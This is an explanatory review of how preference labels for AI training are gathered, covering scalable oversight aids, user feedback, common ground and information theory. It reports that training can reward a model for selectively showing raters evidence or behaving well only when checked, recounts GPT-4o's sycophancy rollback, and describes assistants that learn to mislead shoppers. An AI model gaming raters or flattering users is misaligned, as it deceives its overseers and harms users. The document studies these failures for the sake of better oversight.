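Another aid is a list of possible faults in the output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of some aspect of a text. Raters could read as much of the text as they needed. Half the time, they also saw eight critiques from a model that had read the text, with duplicates removed.

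To check whether the critiques exposed real faults, the team had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. The same people then judged what the raters had found:

| Result for summaries with planted flaws | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

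The critiques helped raters find flaws without making them noticeably less accurate, but raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment also measured fault-finding, not preference labels. Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

A model's critique helps a rater only if it mentions the fault. Saunders and colleagues found that their models appeared to recognise some flawed answers without being able to write a convincing critique of them. There was no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

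In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT, using RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where at least one bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Critiques of code with no known bug were harder to rate consistently, and training on them produced worse critics.

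CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless. But it sometimes reported nonexistent bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

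McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library. A critic can help with both, but CriticGPT receives only the request and the answer, so it cannot supply task context that the rater lacks. In the release-notes example, such a critic would probably make matters worse, because it would point out that draft B leaves out bulk export and so give the rater another reason to choose draft A. The critic would have to read the repository to be useful here.

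### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. Each has an incentive to point out what the other omitted, which is why Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for selective citation.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with judges who could not see the source text. Two debaters who had read a short story each argued for a different answer to a question about it. They could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. When language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

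Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on more kinds of task but used only models as judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information. This suggests that debate works partly by giving the judge context about the task.

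These tests used questions with a known right answer. McAleese and colleagues call multiple-choice questions about unread science-fiction stories a toy setting and argue that researchers now have to test such methods on realistic tasks. For the release notes, a second assistant arguing for draft B could quote the setting that switches off bulk export, but only if it had access to the same repository and found the setting. Neither debater could tell the rater that the readers are customers if the user had never mentioned it.

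### Checking what the model selected

With citations, summaries, critiques and debates, the rater still depends on a model to choose what to show. The danger is greatest when that model is the one being judged, because training then rewards it for showing whatever raises its rating. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the model controls both the events and the rater's observation of them.

The experiments suggest several checks. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is representative. A separate model, rewarded for finding omissions, can search the same files. Developers can also plant faults and count how many of them raters find with the aid, as Saunders and colleagues did. For release notes, some of these faults should be omissions from the evidence, such as the missing setting, because errors visible in the text would test only the rater's attention.

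A more expensive check is to have a few raters read everything, then compare their labels with those of raters who used the aid. If a full reading costs 50 times as much as an ordinary label, rechecking 2% of the comparisons doubles the labelling bill. The developer should choose these comparisons at random, because a model that learned which ones received a full reading could behave well only on those.

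### Asking the person who made the request

The second remedy avoids some of this work. The user in the release-notes example knows who will read the notes and can find out whether bulk export is live. When she labels a response, she can use facts that no outside rater could get from the files.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with a model to the ratings of outsiders who read the same conversations. The users talked to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 about an emotional experience or a factual topic, for about 20 messages in total, and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of these conversations, three outsiders also gave ratings, trying to judge as if they were the user.

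The users' preference ratings correlated only weakly with the outsiders' average. The correlation was 0.14 for emotional conversations, which is not statistically significant, and 0.35 for factual ones. In one conversation, a user described an upcoming move and the model replied, "That's exciting! How are you feeling about it?" The outsiders rated the conversation 3.67 on average, but the user rated it 1.

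The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 on every question (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Noise in their ratings limits how closely even an average of three can match anyone else's. If one outsider's reliability was 0.25, the average would correlate with the users' ratings at only about 0.71 even if the two groups' underlying opinions matched perfectly. At a reliability of 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37. The study therefore can't separate a difference in perspective from noise, but either would be a reason not to substitute these outsiders' ratings for the users' own.

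### When users judge answers based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like answers that use what an assistant knows about them. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and added recent events from their lives. For each of their past questions, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two answers, one with nine relevant entries from the participant's memories and one without. Participants then chose between them. After quality checks, the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people.

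| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory suggested starting at noon, because the profile listed that as the participant's most productive time. The participant thought the answer without memory was much better. An outside rater with the same profile might easily have chosen the one with memory.

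Giving a judge more context about the user does not help if the judge rewards an answer simply for using that context, and autoraters often made that mistake. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, which saw the same memories, chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model chose it 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 predicted the participants' choices with 58% accuracy and the reward model with 53%, while always choosing the answer without memory would have scored 55%. The reward model was slightly more accurate without the memories, at 59%.

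The researchers then trained a small model to predict the participants' choices. It weighed twelve features of each pair, including how relevant the memories were and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions about the user. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people it had not seen in training. Some of this accuracy came from presentation, since the model's two largest weights were for extra headings and extra length.

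None of these figures show how often memory helps in ordinary use, because an autorater had screened each participant's questions and kept only the 15 pairs of answers where memory made the largest difference.

Users are not perfectly consistent either. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for preferences they had originally called strong and 59% for slight ones. If each person had a stable preference and expressed it with the same probability both times, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 percentage points either way, and some participants may have changed their minds. But one label from a user is still a noisy measure of what that user wants, even when the user has all the context.

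### When users approve of an answer that does not help them

Repeating the question would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't correct a preference for flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

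Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from user ratings. But the episode shows that people with full user context can miss a serious fault and rate a model favourably.

People may also fail to notice the behaviour that matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined answers that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. They distinguished comforting the person from endorsing their account, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Asking the model to act as a friend increased endorsement and asking it to act as a therapist reduced it, but both instructions made the answers more comforting.

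Two people with clinical training and 94 members of the public then judged some of the answers. By majority vote, the public raters identified only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. The public also rated the two personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

This is indirect evidence about users, because the public raters were reading answers to other people's posts. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40), and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly may be the right response. Still, judging whether an answer comforts the person who asked or only confirms their view takes expertise that person may not have.

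Domain experts, by contrast, lack the user's context. A therapist can recognise when an answer endorses the user's account but does not know whether that account is accurate. One solution is to have the user judge whether an answer fits their situation and the expert judge whether it meets professional standards. The developer then has to decide how much each judgment counts, which a single preference label would have left unstated.

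### Feedback after the consequences

Users often give feedback before they know whether an answer worked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, which means collecting feedback later or first showing the rater the answer's likely consequences. The rater can then judge the outcome instead of having to predict it.

One experiment used an assistant that advises shoppers and knows more about the products than they do. When simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, training on those ratings made them more satisfied but worse off, because the assistant learned to make products sound suitable. In the alternative method, a model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the shopper used that information to rate the advice. Assistants trained this way served the shoppers' goals better than those trained on immediate feedback, and they also did better in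 a study with human participants.

In the release-notes example, the user may not know on Thursday whether bulk export is live. If she thinks it probably is, she prefers draft A. By Monday she knows that export was off, and she prefers B. She can make this comparison even if she published only one draft, because the new fact is relevant to both. She would learn about other consequences, such as customers' complaints about the wording, only for the draft she published.

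Real hindsight is slow. Many users will never come back to give it, and by the time others do, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the answer. Simulated hindsight is immediate, but the rater must trust the simulation. If the simulating model has no information that bulk export is off, it will describe customers using the feature successfully.

### Privacy

The facts that would most improve a label are often ones a user would not want a stranger to read. An earlier chat may contain medical details or the names of colleagues, and a private repository usually belongs to an employer who has not agreed to show it to contractors.

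Limiting this exposure takes a lot of work, as the procedure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows. Participants used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to turn their history into a profile, so they never uploaded full conversations. The prompt included instructions to leave out names, addresses and employers, and participants could edit the result before submitting it. For any public release of the data, the researchers' rules require replacing people and places with consistent placeholders and blurring details that could identify someone when combined. The researchers acknowledge that even this does not make personal stories anonymous.

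Removing details can also remove the reason for a preference. If "my manager at the clinic" becomes "a colleague", a reader may no longer see why the user preferred the more cautious answer. The researchers' rules therefore exclude a comparison from the released data when redaction changes the basis of the choice. This protects the accuracy of the remaining labels, but the data will contain too few of the cases where private context mattered most.

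If the user provides the label, no outside rater has to read her history. The reward model must still be given it, because otherwise her reasons would be hidden context, so the developer has to keep and process her memories. The researchers warn that predicting someone would like a personalised answer is not consent to collect or retain the information behind it.

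## How shared background lets a short hint stand for a long instruction

The user in the release-notes example may know everything relevant to her choice of draft, but her label conveys very little of it. A label is a hint, a message too short to make its full meaning clear, so the receiver has to fill in the rest from background knowledge. People constantly interpret hints this way, and they do it best with partners who share their knowledge.

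### One label carries at most one bit

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives Shannon's formula:

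I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Let X be what the user wants and Y her label. H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty before the label arrives, H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards, and I(X; Y) is the information the label carries about X. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, however much the user knows. It usually carries less, because people choose inconsistently. If two drafts are equally likely to be the better one and she picks the better one 73% of the time, her label carries about 0.16 bits about which is better.

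Suppose cleaning up release notes involves ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep ticket numbers, sort entries by component or mention features that are still switched off, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible instructions. An assistant that considers them equally likely needs ten bits to find the right one. The user prefers draft B. Even if her label is correct and rules out half of the instructions, 512 remain, and the assistant can't tell whether she liked B's length, its plain English or the fact that it left out bulk export.

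Another assistant has seen thousands of published release notes. It considers only two of the 1,024 instructions plausible, one typical of notes for customers and one typical of notes for engineers. Each settles all ten decisions, so the same label leaves a single instruction. The label still supplied only one bit, and the other nine came from the assistant's existing assumptions. Reward models have similar assumptions because developers usually build them from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

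The assumptions can also exclude the right answer. If this user writes for customers but wants to keep the ticket numbers because her support staff look them up, neither instruction fits, and no number of labels will lead the assistant to the one she wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in robots that learn from people who physically correct their movements. Even methods that track uncertainty fail here, because they assume that one of the robot's hypotheses is right.

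### Theories of common ground

*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of Alan, who mentions "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. Barbara could hear every word and still think he meant real dogs, so the two must reach the mutual belief that he is talking about his feet.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners expect a speaker to say as much as necessary and to be truthful, relevant and clear, and that they look for a meaning that fits those expectations. Relevance theory, a later account that Abbaschian also summarises, holds that listeners accept the first interpretation that seems relevant enough. This saves effort, but it goes wrong when the listener's assumptions differ from the speaker's, because an interpretation the speaker didn't intend then comes to mind first.

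One account of what speaker and listener need to share comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines common ground as the propositions that people in a conversation accept and take one another to accept. These propositions leave open a set of possible situations, and each new assertion that people accept rules out the situations that contradict it. If the user and the assistant already take for granted that the readers are customers, the request "clean up the release notes" only has to narrow down the ways of writing for customers.

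The psychologist Herbert Clark focused more on how people come to share those propositions. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), a speaker offers a description, and the two partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Clark and Brennan call this grounding. People try to keep their joint effort low, so they stop once they understand each other well enough for their present purpose. They can base common ground on what they both see, what they have already told each other, or membership of the same community.

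Preference labelling leaves out the acceptance step, so a rater who picks draft B never finds out whether the reward model learned "write for customers" or "write less", and has no chance to correct it.

### Descriptions that shrink with repetition

In the 1960s, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that when people repeatedly described unfamiliar figures to a partner, their descriptions became shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used tangrams, which are silhouettes made from simple geometric shapes. A director described the figures one at a time to a matcher, who had the same figures in a different order and had to identify each one.

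*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) follows one pair through six trials. The partners needed 54 words and six turns to settle on a figure in the first trial, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth. Four words were enough by then because both partners remembered the earlier trials.

Some short references don't describe the object at all. In a later experiment with pictures of baskets, a director referred to one basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". Someone who had all the pictures but no memory of the session could not have known which basket the director meant.

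Pairs also become more accurate as they repeat the task. *TRACE* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs' accuracy with tangrams rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), matchers who replied to the director made errors 20% of the time in the first round, compared with 23% for those who silently chose a figure. The difference is not statistically significant, and matchers may have spoken up mainly when a figure was hard, so it is weak evidence about whether asking helps.

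A new partner has none of this history. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, estimated how much this history matters by combining rounds from the transcripts of 42 human pairs. Both speakers in a combined round had described the same shape before, but not to each other. The odds that a turn contained a label both speakers used were almost seven times as high in the real pairs as in the combined ones. Different pairs seldom used the same label, such as "the batman", and Wang and colleagues found only 14 shared expressions in 21 combined dialogues.

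This only approximates a change of partner. It shows that strangers would rarely choose the same label, but some would surely understand "the batman" the first time they heard it. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark tested understanding more directly, with people who listened in on a pair's whole conversation. These overhearers heard the same words as the matcher but identified fewer figures, because they could not ask questions or object to a description.

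*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments by Krauss and Susan Fussell in which speakers overestimated how much knowledge they shared with a partner. The speakers often started with a minimal description and used the partner's reaction to judge when to add more.

### The rational speech act model

Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, describe an older theory in which a speaker picks a description just detailed enough to single out one of several alternatives. To point out a small circle among larger circles and other small shapes, you have to say "the small circle". The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this idea into an algorithm and adds a listener who knows that speakers choose their words this way.

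Suppose an assistant has three drafts of the release notes. One is short and plain, one is short and technical, and one is long and technical. The user can say only "short", "long", "plain" or "technical" to tell the assistant which draft to send, and she says "short".

1. A literal listener keeps only the drafts that fit the word: L0(d | w) ∝ P(d) if word w is true of draft d, and 0 otherwise. P(d) is how likely the listener thought draft d was beforehand, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. If all three drafts were equally likely, "short" leaves the two short ones at 50% each.
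2. A speaker favours words that would lead the literal listener to the right draft: S(w | d) ∝ L0(d | w)^α. The exponent α measures how strongly she favours clear words, and here it is 1. If she wanted the short plain draft, "plain" would identify it with certainty and "short" only half the time, so she would say "short" with probability 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If she wanted the short technical draft, "short" and "technical" would be equally good, and she would say "short" 50% of the time.
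3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L1(d | w) ∝ P(d) × S(w | d). The odds are 33 to 50, so the listener gives the short plain draft 40% and the short technical draft 60%.

The word "short" describes both drafts equally well, but it now suggests the technical one, because a user who wanted the plain draft would probably have called it "plain". If the user chooses her words more carefully (α = 4), the technical draft's share rises to 89%.

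In the next case, the assistant starts from a different assumption. It believes the readers are customers, so before the user says anything, it considers the short plain draft 80% likely and each of the other two 10% likely. The user still wants the short technical draft, considers all three drafts equally likely, and says "short".

| What the assistant assumes (α = 1) | Short plain draft | Short technical draft |
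|---|---|---|
| All three drafts are equally likely | 40% | 60% |
| The short plain draft is 80% likely, but the user thinks all three are equally likely | 84% | 16% |
| The short plain draft is 80% likely, and the user thinks so too | 95% | 5% |

The user says the same word, but the assistant now sends the wrong draft. It is most confident in the last row, where it also wrongly treats the user as sharing its assumption. If she did share it, she would foresee the misreading and say "technical" 82% of the time, and the assistant would then send the right draft 71% of the time. So a prior that strongly favors one reading can still support short messages, provided both sides take it into account.

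### Feedback that teaches and feedback that reports

The same reasoning applies when a person gives feedback. Suppose the user deletes the bulk export entry from draft A but leaves the ticket numbers. If she was only reporting a fault, her edit shows little more than that the entry was wrong. If she was teaching the assistant, she would have removed everything it should avoid next time, so the ticket numbers must be fine. An assistant that assumes she was teaching learns more from the edit, but if she left the ticket numbers because she ran out of time, it will wrongly conclude that they are fine.

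A user can also use a preference label to teach the assistant. If she finds two drafts equally good, she might choose the plainer one because the assistant has been getting too technical. An assistant that treats her label as a report of which draft she likes will wrongly conclude that she prefers the plainer one.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) argue in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that robots should assume people are teaching them. When a teacher chooses informative actions and the learner interprets them as such, the learner draws stronger conclusions from fewer examples, and they argue that robots can benefit in the same way.

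Milli and Danan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the person is not actually teaching. In their opening example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. If grass were allowed, a person who was just walking somewhere would be equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it was allowed. If the robot started with even odds, it should now put the chance that grass is allowed at 33% (0.25/0.75) if the person was just walking, and at zero if the person was teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain on weak evidence. If it wrongly assumes that a teacher is just walking, it is too cautious but still favours the right answer.

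Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share. The first word in each pair below is what the person does, and the second is what the robot assumes the person is doing:

U(teach, teach) ≥ U(teach, report) ≥ U(report, report) ≥ U(report, teach)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. First, a robot that assumes teaching gives the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with that teacher. Second, a teacher by definition does at least as well as a reporter with a robot that assumes reporting, so that robot does no worse if the person turns out to be a teacher. Third, a robot that assumes reporting gives the best response to a reporter, so switching to the teaching assumption can't improve its result.

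They also tested this on data from 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew a learner would watch them, and they also earned the learner's points. The robot had to infer the rules from a participant's path.

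As the theory predicts, robots did worse when they assumed that people who were reporting were teaching than when they made the opposite mistake. But the robot that assumed reporting also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. One reason is that people taught in different ways or hardly at all. The teacher model fitted only 70% of them better than the reporter model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate in the simulation. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

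A more accurate model of people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a small example in which one model predicts people's actions better than another but is worse for inferring their goals from those actions.

The experiment used simple robots and coloured tiles, but the caution seems to apply even more strongly to ordinary preference labels. A paid rater has little room to teach, because they do not choose which two drafts to compare and can give only two possible answers. A user who writes a correction can teach more, but may not try to.

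### Reference games with language models

A model can complete a hint correctly only if it has roughly the background the sender expects. Several groups tested this by giving models the same games as the human pairs.

In Jones, Lombardi and colleagues' *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), partners took turns describing and identifying ten tangrams, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-5 played with people and with copies of itself.

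| Partners | Accuracy, first → last block | Words per description, first → last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | about 30 in the last block |

Two copies of GPT-5 clearly learned something from each other, as their accuracy started at about 56% and they made almost no errors by the fourth block. They used long geometric descriptions. People described a figure by what it resembled, such as an ice skater, in 68% of descriptions, compared with 5% for the GPT-5 pairs. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

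Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, write briefly and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Pairs of a human and GPT-5 now used about as few words as human pairs, but they still made more errors. Copies of GPT-5 given the same instructions did very well together. The researchers conclude that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures, and that instructions about style can't provide these.

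In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs each put 12 baskets in order four times and could talk freely. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% as they used fewer and fewer words. When GPT-5.2 gave the directions and a person followed them, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, which is closer to giving a model feedback, first-round accuracy was the lowest of all the pairings and did not improve.

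Zeng and colleagues say these results show "no hint of any ability to build common ground", a stronger claim than their data support. Accuracy fell partly because GPT-5.2 began to describe baskets in the wrong order, a failure to keep track of the task. The researchers had also switched off the model's extended reasoning to keep its replies fast. Without it, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%, but pairs with it finished the last round at 92% or 100%. There were at most two runs at each setting, and a pair that begins with 11 of 12 baskets right has little room to improve. The descriptions did stay long at every setting.

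A side experiment with different models fits Jones and colleagues' explanation. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the pair placed 25% of the baskets correctly in the first round, compared with 92% for two copies of GPT-5.2. With the roles reversed, the pair placed 33% correctly. These pairs also had at most two runs each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is wide. Two copies of one model share the same training, so they have as much background in common as any two partners could.

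Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from a set of 24. Pairs succeeded more often when the partner giving instructions could see the work so far. But they did not improve over four puzzles, even though the same pieces came back. In one session, a person told the model to turn a striped piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed that piece the old way, and the person had to repeat the correction.

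People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers, and people picked up this shorthand, writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0".

### Whether models only appear to have common ground

Sceptics hold that successful exchanges with a model give a false impression of common ground. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no stable representation of common ground, and that a reliable system would need an explicit one, built with conventional software. He does not test this experimentally. A model could lack a stable representation and still interpret most hints correctly.

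Wang and colleagues supply the best experimental support for the sceptics. They had pairs of GPT-5 instances play a tangram game, and the pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds. The partners used the same words because they were the same model describing the same shapes, rather than because they had agreed on names as people do. Wording that both partners used appeared in 98% of their turns, and this figure stayed the same when the researchers combined rounds from different pairs, as they had done with the human transcripts. Near the end of a session, GPT-5's descriptions still had about 90% of their original content words, while human descriptions had about 30%.

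The measure was 98% with or without shared history, but it could have missed a real effect of that history. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for human turns, and two descriptions as long as GPT-5's are almost certain to share some wording. A finer measure of how much wording the partners reused did show a small effect. GPT-5 pairs also saw each shape fewer times than people did, because the researchers ended a session as soon as a model gave away the answer.

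Long descriptions may also reflect what developers train models to do. Nobody penalized GPT-5 for extra words. Jones and colleagues cite work by Vaduguru and others, who trained a model for both success and brevity. That model developed short names that human listeners understood.

Understanding a hint and producing one are different skills, and understanding matters more when a model receives feedback. Zeng and colleagues report that Hua and Artzi tested four models in 2024 on descriptions that got shorter from round to round. The models could often follow the shortened descriptions, although accuracy ranged from about 40% to nearly perfect across models. They had more trouble shortening descriptions they wrote themselves.

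Models also fill in the unstated details of many everyday requests without difficulty. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, asked ChatGPT for a scrambled-egg recipe in a few simple steps. Its answer specified two to three eggs, a non-stick pan and medium-low heat, none of which the request had mentioned. They also gave it three people's descriptions of the same kitchen task and asked for short commands that a robot could follow. It succeeded except with "make right around corner of counter", which took a second prompt. The recipe is the better example of filling in a hint, because the kitchen descriptions already spelled out nearly every movement, but it is a single example and doesn't show how often models succeed.

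Lindes and Skiker give the order "Cook dinner" as a hard case. A spouse understands it, but a household robot would need to know who is eating, what they like and what is in the kitchen. A model can learn from text how people in general cook eggs or write release notes, which helps a lot with requests that anyone might make, but not who a particular user's readers are. She may have told the model in an earlier chat, but it may still get this wrong, since the participants who had to correct GPT-4.1 twice had also already told it what it needed to know.

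People do not always notice or repair such failures. Abbaschian cites an experiment in which people were less likely to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew their partner was artificial. When a user lets a misunderstanding stand, the model has no correction to learn from, and the developer may count the conversation as a success.

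## What a difference in background costs, and when to ask or write the task out

A user who suspects that an assistant will misread a hint can send a longer message. Theorists have worked out how much longer it has to be, given how far the two sides' expectations differ.

### The price of different expectations

Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, study a sender who wants to convey one message from a known list. P(m) is the probability of message m by the sender's expectations, and Q(m) is its probability by the receiver's. The two sets of expectations are α-close if, for every message m,

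Q(m)/α ≤ P(m) ≤ α × Q(m)

With α = 1, the sender and receiver have identical expectations. With α = 4, a message that the sender thinks is 20% likely can be anywhere from 5% to 80% likely for the receiver. α was about 3.3 in the earlier example from the rational speech act model, where the user thought three drafts equally likely and the assistant gave one of them 80%.

The other quantity is the entropy of the sender's expectations:

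H(P) = sum over all m of P(m) × log(1/P(m))

Logarithms here are to base 2. Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to send a message when the sender and receiver have the same expectations. It is 1 bit for two equally likely messages and 10 bits for 1,024.

In 2011 Juba and colleagues devised a code that a receiver always understands, provided the expectations are α-close. Its average length is at most

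H(P) + 2 log α + 2

It works as follows.

1. The sender and receiver have the same codebook, which gives every message its own endless random string of zeros and ones.
2. The sender transmits the opening bits of the string for m. She stops once every other message whose string opens the same way has a probability, by her own expectations, below P(m)/α².
3. The receiver finds all the messages whose strings open with those bits and picks the one he thinks most likely.

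The receiver always picks m. His probability for any rival is at most α times the sender's, so it is below P(m)/α, while his probability for m is at least P(m)/α. He may underrate the right message and overrate a wrong one, and the sender needs log α extra bits to guard against each possibility.

If the two sides can accept misunderstandings at a rate e, the average length can instead be about

H(P) + log α + log(1/e) + 1

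The ten yes-or-no decisions about release notes give 1,024 possible instructions, and the user can name any one of them outright with 10 bits. Suppose H(P) = 1, as when two instructions are almost equally likely and the rest have hardly any chance.

| Gap between expectations | No errors | Up to 10% errors | Up to 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 4 | 7 bits | 7.3 bits | 6 bits |
| α = 16 | 11 bits | 9.3 bits | 8 bits |
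| α = 64 | 15 bits | 11.3 bits | 10 bits |

At α = 4, a hint with a guarantee is three bits shorter than naming the instruction. At α = 16 it is one bit longer, and the two are equally long at an α of about 11. Allowing errors at a rate e shortens the guaranteed length only if 1/e is below 2α. At α = 4, that means an error rate above 12.5%, so allowing 25% errors saves one bit and allowing 10% saves nothing.

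The sender needs messages this long to be safe with any α-close receiver, but a particular sender and receiver may need much shorter ones. In this example, both sides would still rank the same two instructions highest at α = 4, and if they knew that, one bit would usually be enough.

However, no code can do much better in every case. Braverman and Juba prove that for any error-free code and any large enough α, there is a pair of expectations for which the sender needs nearly 2 log α extra bits. In their hard case, there are about k² messages, and the sender is almost certain which one she will send. The receiver considers k + 1 of the messages, including hers, far likelier than the rest. The sender doesn't know which ones he favours, so she has to rule out nearly every other message, which takes about twice as many bits as he needs to choose among his k + 1 candidates.

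### What the results assume

The sender has to know α, or at least an upper limit on it. A user who believes α is 2 when it is 16 will end her message too early, and it may then fit a wrong instruction to which the assistant assigns a higher probability.

Both sides also need the same random codebook, made independently of what either expects. Haramaty and Sudan (2012), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, discuss the suggestion that a common language provides one, since a dictionary offers both short, ambiguous words and longer, precise phrases for the same meaning. They call this a convenient assumption with little empirical support, because people's beliefs may well shape their dictionary.

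Haramaty and Sudan illustrate the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, who rank the same films. Both know that no film's position differs by more than two places between their lists. Alice wants to tell Bob her favourite. Bob knows it is one of his own top three, so he needs only about 1.6 bits of information to identify it, but Alice doesn't know which three those are. If they share a random codebook, she can tell him in a fixed number of bits, however many films there are. Without one, the number of bits that Haramaty and Sudan's methods need grows very slowly with the length of the list, and they leave open whether any method can avoid this growth.

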